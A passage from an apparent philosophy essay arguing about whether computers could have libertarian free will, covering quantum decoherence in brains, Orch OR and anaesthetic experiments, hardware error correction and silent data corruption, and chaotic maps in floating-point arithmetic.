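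The physicist Henry Stapp argued in 1993 that uncertainty of this kind could affect a whole brain. Tegmark (1999) summarizes his reasoning in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. A brain could settle into any of a huge number of patterns of activity. The pattern depends sensitively on the initial conditions at a few synapses, which depend on the locations of a small number of calcium atoms. Each of these atoms may be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possible locations. If so, the brain should evolve into a superposition of different patterns.

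Tegmark adopts this assumption for illustration and imagines someone who counts silently to three, then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. The outcome is undetermined on a collapse interpretation of quantum mechanics, but not on the many-worlds interpretation or in Bohm's theory. These interpretations agree about what a neuroscientist would observe, so brain recordings alone cannot establish premise 2. Physicists would also need grounds for choosing an interpretation on which quantum outcomes are irreducibly random.

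Quantum events may also account for only a small part of the variability in behaviour. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* says that the human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, whose activity makes people far more unpredictable than quantum uncertainty alone would. This matters for predicting people, but a defender of premise 2 needs only some choices to depend partly on a quantum event.

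### Tegmark's calculation

Tegmark mainly addressed a more ambitious idea, that the brain works as a quantum computer. A quantum computer has to keep its parts in superposition while it calculates. Superpositions are fragile because of decoherence. If an object's surroundings interact with it in a way that depends on its location, they carry away information about that location, and the possible locations can no longer interfere with one another. The object then behaves as if it were in one place or another, with a certain probability for each.

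Tegmark calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in through the membrane of its axon, the long fibre that carries the spike. He estimated their number N as

N = πdLf · ε₀(U₁ − U₀) / (qh)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the axon, f is the fraction of its surface without insulation, and h is the thickness of the membrane. U₁ − U₀ is the change in voltage, q is the charge of one ion, and ε₀ is a physical constant, the permittivity of a vacuum. For an axon 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, with a thousandth of its surface bare, a membrane 8 nanometres thick and a change of 0.1 volts, N is about a million. In a superposition of firing and resting, a million ions would each be both inside and outside the cell, in places roughly 10 nanometres apart.

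Particles at body temperature have a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, much less than the distance across the membrane. One collision is therefore enough to reveal which side of the membrane an ion is on, and one ion is enough to reveal whether the neuron has fired. If N ions each undergo Λ collisions per second, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ) seconds, which is 10⁻²⁰ seconds for collisions with water molecules or other ions. The electrical influence of nearby ions would by itself destroy the superposition in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A spike takes around a thousandth of a second, and thought and speech take longer still. Tegmark concluded that the brain computes classically, as Klaus Hepp had earlier conjectured. Hepp and the neuroscientist Christof Koch were also sceptical in a short article in *Nature* in 2006.

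*Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) endorses Tegmark's calculation as careful and conservative, but *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels* (2014) objects that his model of ions crossing a membrane ignores the real structure of ion channels. The objection is fair, but Tegmark found that even a neuron that fired by moving a single ion would decohere in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A better model would have to make that time ten billion times longer to match even the fastest spikes.

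Decoherence is a much weaker objection to premise 2 than to the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. It quickly turns a superposition into a set of alternatives with probabilities, but on a collapse interpretation, which of them becomes real is still undetermined. Tegmark grants that some "apparent randomness" remains, and says that a programmer who wanted to simulate a brain could supply that randomness with a random number generator. Prisco's original argument required only random bit flips in the brain, and Kane's account of the businesswoman requires only noise that the past does not determine, so neither depends on a superposition lasting.

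### Microtubules and anaesthetics

The best-known theory that does require lasting superpositions is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. Its main claim, as described in Ma and Wang (2026), *Quantum theories of consciousness*, is that a group of tubulin molecules in superposition collapses by itself after a time t = ℏ/E_G, where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of mass in superposition. According to the theory, each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience.

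Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that conscious understanding does something no algorithm can do. He looked to collapse for a physical process with this property, not for randomness. Such a process would distinguish brains from digital computers, but it would not automatically support premise 2, because a process that no algorithm can compute may still have only one possible outcome given the past.

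Tegmark also calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that he had modelled the wrong superposition. He had considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once, tens of nanometres apart along the tube, while Orch OR concerns separations about as small as an atomic nucleus. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, they accepted his result for whole neurons. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the corrected time for microtubules as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

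| Process | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski, as Khan and colleagues report) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Time to collapse in the first version of Orch OR | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Time to collapse in the version of 2014 | 10⁻⁷ |
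| Spike in a neuron | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

Even the corrected time is at least 250 times too short for the first version of the theory. It is long enough for the 2014 version, which has other difficulties. Collapses would occur ten million times a second, so the theory needs a further mechanism to connect them with the much slower rhythms of thought. Each collapse would also involve about 10¹⁵ tubulin molecules in a shared superposition.

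Recent experimental work has concentrated on anaesthetics. If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, anaesthetics should disrupt those processes, and drugs that stabilize microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetize. Khan and colleagues tested the second prediction on eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and measured how long it took to lose the reflex to turn over when laid on its back. They did this in several sessions before and after injecting the rats with epothilone B, which stabilizes microtubules. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight rats showed an increase.

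The main weakness of the study is that every session with epothilone B came after the sessions without it, so the rats may simply have grown used to isoflurane. On the researchers' most cautious estimate, tolerance could explain about 40 of the 69 seconds. Four rats that they measured over some 70 days without epothilone B also took 69 seconds longer in the last sessions than in the first. When the researchers excluded eight outliers from the main experiment, the confidence interval shrank to 13–43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds they allowed for tolerance. A control group given the same sessions over the same period without epothilone B would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

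Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues broadly replicated the finding in mice in 2025, using different drugs that act on microtubules. In *Conscious active inference II*, Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, calls this a dramatic confirmation. Both results suggest that microtubules affect how isoflurane works, but neither experiment measured a quantum state. Khan and colleagues accept that the explanation could be classical. For instance, isoflurane might impair the transport of materials along microtubules and so weaken signals between neurons. Isoflurane also has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies one in a channel that releases calcium inside cells.

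Other experiments have looked for quantum effects in microtubules outside the living brain. In 2023 Kalra and colleagues used light to excite tryptophan, a building block of tubulin, and measured how far the energy travelled along the microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that it travelled 6.6 nanometres normally, 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another, etomidate. A classical model in which energy hops from molecule to molecule has difficulty explaining the distance. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues found that large numbers of tryptophan molecules in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light cooperatively, which is a quantum effect. Ma and Wang stress that most of this evidence comes from preparations outside the living body, and that it is uncertain whether it applies to intact brains. Neither experiment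 tested whether the effects influence spikes or decisions.

Two other quantum theories also lack convincing support. The physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the spins of phosphorus nuclei in small calcium phosphate clusters could link distant neurons. Chen and colleagues tested a consequence of this in 2020 by giving anaesthetized mice one of two calcium isotopes, only one of which has nuclear spin. Both isotopes made the anaesthesia lighter, with no significant difference between them. In 2022 Kerskens and López-Pérez reported a signal that followed the heartbeat in brain scans of awake people, and interpreted it as a sign of quantum entanglement. A critic replied that blood flow and pulsation could produce the same signal. Ma and Wang found no independent replication, and conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly meets all three of their criteria: physical feasibility,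 explanatory adequacy and testability.

Even if Orch OR were fully confirmed, premise 2 would still need further argument. Experiments so far have tested whether microtubules have quantum properties and whether anaesthetics act on them. Nobody has tested whether an animal can make different choices from the same starting brain state.

### Mitchell and Sapolsky

In 2023 two biologists published books that draw opposite conclusions about free will from brain research. In *Free Agents*, Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin claims that indeterminacy in nervous systems gives organisms room to choose. He argues that the lowest-level physical events leave more than one future open, and that the organism's own organization, including its goals and memories, can then influence which one comes about.

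In *Determined*, Robert Sapolsky of Stanford University argues that earlier events, including a person's genes and upbringing, determine what that person wants and intends. The philosopher John Martin Fischer writes in a review that Sapolsky wants to rid readers of the belief that they are free, morally responsible or even active agents. Sapolsky also rejects quantum randomness as a source of free will. He thinks its effects are too small to reach behaviour, and that if they did reach it, they would make people erratic rather than free.

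In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) replies to Sapolsky, whom he takes to treat the mind as an already configured algorithm that can give only one answer in each situation. He thinks this misdescribes how people decide, because no algorithm could list in advance everything that might matter in a new situation. People therefore have to "tune the algorithm" as they go.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of a person as a fixed table of responses. But a deterministic system can also revise its own rules, as a program does when it learns from its mistakes. If the person's state and surroundings determine the revisions, only one answer is possible. Mitchell therefore also needs the claim from *Free Agents* that neural events are undetermined, and the evidence for that claim is no stronger than the evidence for premise 2.

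Sapolsky's case is also incomplete. Evidence that genes, hormones and childhood influence a choice, even strongly, does not show that they leave only one choice possible. Research on noise in neurons does not settle whether they do, because it has not shown whether the remaining variability is undetermined or merely hard to trace. His claim that randomness could not make anyone free is a version of the luck objection and does not depend on biology. Mitchell can answer that the organism selects among the open possibilities according to its goals, not by chance. But if the same organism with the same goals could still have done otherwise, one can ask what made the difference, as in the replay test.

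### If brains are effectively deterministic

If Sapolsky is right that quantum events make no difference to behaviour, brains would be effectively deterministic. Undetermined events would still occur in them, but would average out before they could affect a choice. Premise 2 would then be false, and the argument would give no reason to treat computers differently from people.

Libertarians could reasonably ask how far this supposition extends. Kane's theory requires undetermined events only in difficult choices that shape a person's character, and Balaguer's only in torn decisions. Reliable responses to a touch on a mouse's whiskers show little about such moments, when even a tiny difference might settle the outcome. A brain could behave almost deterministically most of the time and still make a few undetermined decisions. To refute these libertarians, neuroscientists would have to show that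 these choices are determined too, and no experiment has come close to showing this.

If they did show it, people who accept premise 1 would have to conclude that nobody is free. Anyone still confident that humans make free choices would have to give up premise 1, and with it this reason for denying that computers have free will.

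## An ordinary processor: how digital hardware excludes random bit flips

Premise 3 of the numbered argument is that designers build digital computers so that no undetermined event contributes to what the computers do. The electrons in a processor obey quantum mechanics, and on standard interpretations some of their behaviour is irreducibly random. Heat also jostles them, as it does the ion channels in a neuron. Yet a working processor that starts twice from the same state, with the same program and input, goes through the same sequence of bits, because engineers have made the bits insensitive to small disturbances.

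### Voltages, gates and the clock

Most circuits represent a bit by the voltage on a wire. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) uses a black-and-white picture to explain why these circuits use only two values. Suppose a circuit represents the brightness of each point by a voltage between 0 and 1 volts and sends the picture through a chain of components that should copy it. Each component turns an input of V volts into V + ε volts, where ε is a small error. The next component cannot correct this error, since V + ε is also the right voltage for a slightly different brightness. The errors accumulate along the chain and the picture comes out blurred.

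Digital circuits avoid random bit flips by using two voltage ranges with a gap between them. A component reads any voltage below the gap as 0 and any voltage above it as 1, and designers do not rely on any particular behaviour inside the gap. They also require the component sending a bit to output a voltage further from the gap than the receiver needs. MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a set of worked problems, gives suitable voltages for one inverter, a logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

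| Bit | Voltage the sender produces | Voltage the receiver accepts | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 1 V | At most 3.5 V | 2.5 V |
| 1 | At least 6 V | At least 5 V | 1 V |

The noise margin is the largest disturbance a wire can pick up without the receiver misreading the bit. If one inverter sends a 0 at 1 volt and noise raises it to 3 volts, the next inverter still reads a 0 and outputs a fresh 1 of at least 6 volts. The noise on the first wire therefore doesn't add to the noise on the next. Modern chips run at much lower voltages but restore signals the same way.

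Restoration depends on amplification. As the input rises from 3.5 to 5 volts, the inverter's output must fall from at least 6 volts to at most 1, so a change of 1.5 volts produces a change of at least 5. A component that never amplifies cannot have a noise margin. A chaotic network of neurons amplifies small differences, but a logic gate amplifies them only in the gap between the two ranges. Within each range it shrinks them, so a random movement of electrons that slightly changes a voltage does not change the bit. The exact voltages in a processor can therefore be undetermined while its bits follow a fixed rule.

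Designers can make it extremely rare for noise to exceed the margin, but they cannot rule it out. If the noise follows a bell curve and the margin is ten times its standard deviation, about one reading in 10²³ will cross the margin in the harmful direction.

Engineers must also control a quantum effect. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. A thin layer of insulation, the gate oxide, separates that terminal from the rest of the transistor. Electrons can tunnel through this layer, crossing a barrier that they would not have enough energy to cross in classical physics. *The case for neurons* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024) gives the resulting leakage as an example of what could make a chip depart from its specification. Engineers can reduce the leakage by using an insulating material that works at a greater thickness. Nobody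 can predict which electron will tunnel next, but so many electrons tunnel that engineers can predict the total leakage and allow for it.

Gates also take time to respond. When an input changes, the output passes through the gap before it settles, and gates further along may briefly produce wrong values. Processors therefore store bits in registers, which copy their inputs only when a regular signal, the clock, rises. The lectures of MIT OpenCourseWare give the condition for this to work:

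t_register + t_logic + t_setup ≤ t_clock

Here t_register is the time a register takes to output a new value, t_logic is the time the value takes to pass through the gates to the next register, t_setup is how long the value must then hold steady before the clock rises again, and t_clock is the time between rises. If the first three are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 nanoseconds, the clock can rise at most 1.25 billion times a second. *Synchronous Timing Constraints* (University of Washington, 2026) explains that the slowest path between any two registers sets the limit for the whole circuit, and that designers can shorten that path by putting another register in the middle.

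The value must also stay steady for a short time after the clock rises. According to Georgia Tech's *Sequential Logic Timing*, a register may behave unpredictably if its input changes too close to the clock's rise. Inside the processor, designers can prevent this by calculating the delays. A key press can come at any time, so designers usually send such signals through extra registers, which almost always gives the signals time to settle.

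### Checking the design and the chip

Engineers check a processor in two stages, and these checks are the basis of a theorem by Kleiner and Ludwig about consciousness on computer chips. During *functional verification*, before manufacture, engineers simulate the design, use formal tools to prove that parts of it meet the specification, and run it on hardware that emulates the future chip. The specification is usually an instruction set architecture, such as the x86 architecture of most desktop computers, which states what each instruction must do to the stored bits. During *postsilicon verification*, after manufacture, they run functional and reliability tests on the physical chip and analyse any failures.

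Kleiner and Ludwig describe the result as a chip that behaves exactly as specified, whatever happens at the quantum level. No amount of testing can fully guarantee this. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a tester that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A formal proof can cover every pair, but it applies to the design, so it cannot reveal a flaw in an individual chip.

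### Correcting a flipped bit

Memory needs further protection because it has to keep bits unchanged for long periods. Engineers protect it with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits calculated from the data. Richard Hamming published the best-known family of these codes in 1950. The Hamming (7,4) code stores four data bits in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The encoder chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

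- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose the data bits are 1011, stored in that order in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The data bits in group 1 are 1, 0 and 1, which already contain an even number of 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. Those in group 2 are 1, 1 and 1, so position 2 gets a 1 to make the count even. Those in group 4 are 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 gets a 0. Now suppose a stray particle flips the bit in position 6.

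| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the computer reads the memory, it counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 has two, an even number, so it passes. Group 2 has three and group 4 has one, so both fail. The numbers of the failing groups add up to the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6. Engineers call the pattern of passes and failures the *syndrome*, which here is 110, or 6 in binary. The computer flips the bit at position 6 back, and the program receives the original data, 1011.

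This code cannot correct two flipped bits. If positions 3 and 6 both change, groups 1 and 4 fail, and the syndrome points to position 5. The computer then flips the bit at position 5, which was correct, and returns 0101, so three of the four data bits are wrong.

Server memory usually adds one more parity bit, which makes the total number of 1s even. A single flip makes the total odd, and the computer corrects it as before. Two flips leave the total even, but some groups fail their parity checks, so the computer can report a two-bit error instead of making it worse. A typical arrangement protects 64 data bits with 8 extra bits.

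*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that this protection has gaps. Three or more flips in the same stored word can defeat it, and it cannot catch an error that occurs while the processor is calculating. If a processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory will protect the 5 from bit flips just as it would a correct result.

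### Stray particles and a Belgian election

Engineers call a bit flip that leaves the hardware undamaged a soft error. Cosmic rays can cause soft errors by producing showers of particles in the atmosphere. A particle that hits a chip can release enough charge to change a stored bit. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging can have the same effect when they decay.

The most famous suspected soft error occurred in the Belgian election of 18 May 2003. In Schaerbeek, a municipality of Brussels, one candidate was credited with more preference votes than the candidate's entire list had received. Officials traced the problem to one polling station and recounted its votes from the voters' magnetic cards. The candidate had 4,096 votes too many. This is 2¹², the value of the 13th bit of a binary counter, so changing that bit from 0 to 1 would produce exactly this surplus.

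Experts tested the computer and found no hardware fault (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2003). They could not reproduce the error, and found no instruction in the program that could have caused it. They concluded that a spontaneous, random bit flip was "very probably" responsible. Their account of the incident does not mention cosmic rays, and nothing shows that a particle was involved, though people often retell the story as a cosmic-ray strike. The size of the surplus is good evidence that one bit flipped. The evidence that the flip was random is weaker, because it is mainly the failure to find another cause.

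The election software had no second count to compare with the first. Officials noticed the error because the total was impossible, and they might have missed a flip in a lower position. Changing the fourth bit from 0 to 1, for example, would have given the candidate only eight extra votes.

### Silent data corruption

*Silent data corruption* occurs when an error produces a wrong result without any warning. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake (2026)* describes an early large measurement of it at the physics laboratory CERN. Over six months in 2007, CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data to 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, roughly one byte in a billion.

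Google and Meta later found that some processors calculate wrongly. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) called the faulty parts "mercurial cores", attributed them to small manufacturing defects, and reported finding a few per several thousand machines. These cores are hard to find because they work correctly most of the time. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes a case at Meta in which a simple calculation wrongly returned 0 and rows went missing from a database.

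Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft errors. Meta usually attributes silent data corruption to defects in the silicon. Whether a defect causes an error can depend on the data, the voltage, the clock frequency, the temperature and the age of the chip, so Meta keeps testing chips after they enter service. Meta (2022) reported that short tests run alongside normal work could find 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the remaining 30% required longer tests on machines taken out of service.

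A defect of this kind need not involve irreducible randomness. A core that always gets a certain multiplication wrong at a certain temperature follows a fixed rule, although not the intended one. Some defects may bring a circuit so close to its noise margin that thermal noise determines whether it fails, but the published rates do not separate out these cases.

The best recent figures come from training large AI models, where thousands of chips work together for weeks and one wrong number can affect all of them. *Gemini (2023)*, Google's report on its first Gemini models, calls silent corruption extremely rare but expects it to affect training every week or two. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors, it recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Lockwood's breakdown attributes 148 to faulty processors and only six to silent data corruption. The processors ran for a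 combined 2,400 years or so, so silent data corruption caused about one interruption per 400 processor-years.

For a later model, Google's engineers immediately repeated any training step that looked suspicious. *Gemini 2.5 (2025)* reports that they repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and that 6% of these repeats revealed hardware corruption. By these figures, corruption affected about one step in 6,700, although each step involved an enormous number of calculations on thousands of chips.

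Such counts are probably too low. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product (2026)* argues that reported incidents understate the damage because a fault can produce a plausible wrong value that nobody notices. *LLM-PRISM (2026)* warns that the heavy load of training can expose defects in chips that would pass factory tests. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption (2026)* used three million simulator-hours to study faults in the logic gates of a data-centre processor, and describes patterns in which several bits flip together.

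Many errors make little difference. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small language models during training. The models stored each number as a sign, an exponent that gives its scale and a mantissa that gives its digits. In an experiment on a model with 60 million parameters, only flips in the exponent measurably affected performance. Flips in the highest exponent bits produced results that were not valid numbers. *TrainSDC (2026)* reports that a large immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others leave lasting damage.

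### How nearly true premise 3 is

Premise 3 is true of what engineers aim for and very nearly true of computers in operation. The evidence for this is better than any comparable evidence about brains, because engineers routinely return a computer to an earlier state and run it again, which nobody can do with a fly's brain. Google could expose faults by repeating training steps only because fault-free chips produce the same bits each time. When Altenbernd and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their training runs, the parameters of two runs were identical unless the researchers injected a fault.

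However, the designers' aim of preventing random bit flips is not enough to show that computers lack free will. If an atom in a chip's packaging decays at a random moment and flips a bit, and the flip changes what a program does, then an event that the past did not determine has contributed to the result. Such an event meets the condition in premise 1 on that occasion, even though the designers tried to prevent it. But premise 1 states only a necessary condition, and libertarian theories place further requirements on the randomness.

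Suppose a delivery robot passes someone who has been hurt, and its program scores stopping to call for help at 0.71 and continuing at 0.70. A particle then flips the highest exponent bit of the second score, making it enormous, and the robot continues. The flip is unrelated to anything the program was weighing, and it would have had the same effect if the scores had been 0.99 and 0.01. This resembles Kane's case of pressing the wrong coffee button, where chance interferes with carrying out a choice. The noise in the businesswoman's decision, by contrast, comes from her own competing motives.

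A flip in one of the last digits of a score is a harder case. It can change the decision only if the options are almost tied, so it looks more like the torn decisions that interest Balaguer. But he requires the undetermined event to be the agent's own conscious decision, and a particle strike on a memory cell is not a decision. Such flips are also far too rare, since almost every close comparison takes place without any random error. Kane suggests that a conflict of motives makes the brain more sensitive to noise, so that undetermined events can matter in difficult choices. A close comparison does not make a processor more sensitive, because its voltages have the same noise margins when a program compares 0.71 with 0.70 as when it compares 0.99 with 0.01.

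In the two-stage model, chance only has to supply possibilities for the agent to evaluate. A flipped bit could in principle do this by making a program retrieve the wrong record from memory, one that happened to be relevant. But stray flips are less usable than the steady supply of random numbers that engineers can give a program by adding a noise source. They are at least as likely to damage the part of the program that evaluates the options, or to crash the program.

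A defender of premise 3 can therefore admit that hardware sometimes fails without conceding that the failures bring computers closer to free will. If they did, repairing a computer's defective memory would make the computer a worse candidate for free will, and none of these libertarian theories implies that.

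## A chaotic equation run on a digital computer

Prisco's essay lists both chaos and quantum reality as sources of the uncertainty that free agency requires. A laptop can run a chaotic equation with a few lines of code, so if chaos alone met the requirement in premise 1, computers would already have what Prisco thought only brains had. The doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, is enough to test this.

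### The doubling map

The map x → 2x mod 1 takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6, because twice 0.8 is 1.6.

Any error in the starting value also doubles at every step. An error of ε grows to 2ⁿε after n steps, so it is as large as the whole range of x when n = log₂(1/ε). For an error of one part in ten billion, this takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 steps.

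| Step | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.1000000001 | Error (2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6001 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.507 | 0.107 |
| 33 | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.859 |

(At step 33, adding the error to 0.2 gives 1.059, and the map drops the 1, leaving 0.059.) Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

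Still, the rule gives each x exactly one successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property unique evolution and says that chaotic behaviour always has it, although some popular accounts claim that chaos refutes determinism.

The apparent novelty comes from digits that the starting number already contained, as binary notation shows. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the binary point, so each step brings the next digit to the front. If an observer records only whether x is below one half at each step, her record lists the binary digits of the starting number, which for almost every start look like a series of coin tosses. Bishop (2015), in *Notes to Chaos*, points out that a coarse description like hers produces indeterminism only in what the observer knows,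 and that the equations remain deterministic.

If Gisin is right that the distant digits of physical quantities come into being only as time passes, a physical system that followed the doubling map would have an open future. His claim would not give a computer running the map an open future, because the computer stores a finite number of digits, all present at the start.

### The map in 64-bit arithmetic

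Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps 53 significant binary digits. It cannot store 0.1 exactly, because its binary digits repeat forever. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives the fraction that the machine stores instead, 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵, which is slightly larger than 0.1. The numerator is odd, so the last binary digit is a 1, in the 55th place. Each step of the map discards one place. After 54 steps only the final 1 is left, and the 55th step gives exactly zero, and x stays there.

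| Step | Exact map from 0.1 | 64-bit computer | Binary digits the computer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 | 01101 |
| 51 | 0.8 | 0.8125 | 1101 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 101 |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 01 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 | none |

Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, proves that a 64-bit computer running the equation reaches zero from every starting value in at most 1,074 steps, and in about 53 steps on average if the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

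The collapse happens because the starting number has finitely many binary digits. Rounding during the run does not cause it, since the computer can double these numbers and drop the whole part exactly. Numbers with finitely many binary digits are infinitely rare among the real numbers between 0 and 1, but they are the only ones this format can store. A program could avoid the collapse by storing the start as the fraction 1/10, but then x would repeat the cycle 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 forever.

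### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

Any deterministic machine with a finite number of states must eventually enter a loop if it receives no input. Its state includes everything that affects the next step, such as the contents of its memory and its place in the program. If there are N possible states, the sequence of states after N steps has N + 1 entries, counting the first, so at least one state must appear twice. Whatever followed that state the first time follows it again, and the machine repeats the same sequence from then on.

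A computer that receives no data from outside would eventually repeat itself, but this can take a very long time. A single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and a machine going through a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to reach them all. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. A computer that does receive data from outside need not repeat itself at all. Eventual repetition is therefore a poor reason to say that nothing new happens in real computers.

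Simulated chaos, however, often starts repeating long before it has used every available state. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) demonstrates this with the Gauss map, which takes the fractional part of 1/x, in an 8-bit format with only 49 numbers from 0 to 1. Every starting value leads into a loop. In larger formats, the longest loop grows roughly as the square root of the number of available values.

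Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, calculated how much these loops distort simulation results. They replaced the 2 in the doubling map with other multipliers, for which mathematicians know the exact long-run averages. The 32-bit format has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so the researchers could trace where each one leads and work out the averages a simulation would produce if it ran forever from infinitely many random starts.

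For even multipliers, the result was completely wrong because every starting value ended at zero. For odd multipliers, the errors were small, though about a hundred times larger than rounding would explain. Fractional multipliers gave plausible averages that were wrong by up to 2.5% for 5/4, 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3.

Boghosian and his colleagues trace the errors to missing loops. The exact doubling map has a loop that takes 1/3 to 2/3 and back, but neither number has a finite binary expansion, so a floating-point computer cannot store either one exactly, however many digits it uses. When the multiplier is 3/2, the exact map has loops of every length from three upwards, while the 32-bit version has only ten loops, the longest of 11,050 steps. The researchers conclude that extra precision will not fix the problem, and Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that a quantum computer using floating-point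 numbers would have it too.

Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) qualify this account in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, a later study of four maps, including the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x). Rounding often sends two different numbers to the same successor, after which their paths never separate. In the 32-bit format, fewer than a million of the roughly one billion starting values were still reachable after 100 steps of the logistic map. The averages improved for the first 95 steps, then deteriorated until the error was about 200 times larger. Ah-Weng and Coveney add that weather and climate models have produced good results at low precision, perhaps because they have vastly more states. Boghosian's group had expected complex systems to fare worse than simple ones.

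These errors do not give a computer an open future, because the rounding rule determines them too. If a programmer runs the simulation again from the same bits, it produces the same wrong averages.

### Unpredictability and amplification

Arguments about free will can use chaos as a source of unpredictability, which computers can have. A forecaster who knows the start of a simulation to ten decimal places may be unable to say what it will show after a few dozen steps. Information Philosopher's *Complexity Theory* lists Dennett among the philosophers who appear to think that chaos can supply all the randomness free will needs. That would fit his doubt that quantum randomness is any better than pseudo-random numbers. But chaos cannot satisfy premise 1, which requires events that the past does not fix.

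Simulated chaos is also easier to predict than natural chaos in one respect, because anyone can copy a simulation's exact starting bits and run it on another machine. Nobody can measure the atmosphere that precisely.

Chaos can also amplify events that are already undetermined. In a physical system that behaved like the doubling map, a quantum event that shifted the state by one part in ten billion could determine what the system did 33 steps later. *Is chaos indeterministic?* (Bishop and Kronz, 1999) discusses arguments by Jesse Hobbs and Stephen Kellert that quantum events can influence large chaotic systems in this way. The idea is older than chaos theory. In the 1930s, the physicist Arthur Compton imagined a "massive switch amplifier" that would magnify quantum fluctuations until they could influence a decision. Kane's theory of the businesswoman's choice also relies on chaos as an amplifier.

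A program running the doubling map on a digital computer amplifies differences between stored numbers, but electrical noise almost never changes those numbers because logic gates restore a disturbed voltage first. An analogue circuit that represented x by a voltage and repeatedly doubled it would amplify the noise in that voltage.

A programmer can add randomness deliberately. Ah-Weng and Coveney also tested *stochastic rounding*, in which the computer rounds each result up or down at random, with a higher probability for the nearer value. Stochastic rounding made no difference to the doubling map, whose results never need rounding. In the other maps, chaos could amplify the random differences. If the random numbers came from a quantum source, the outcome would be undetermined, but only because of that source.

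### Lloyd's unpredictable deciders

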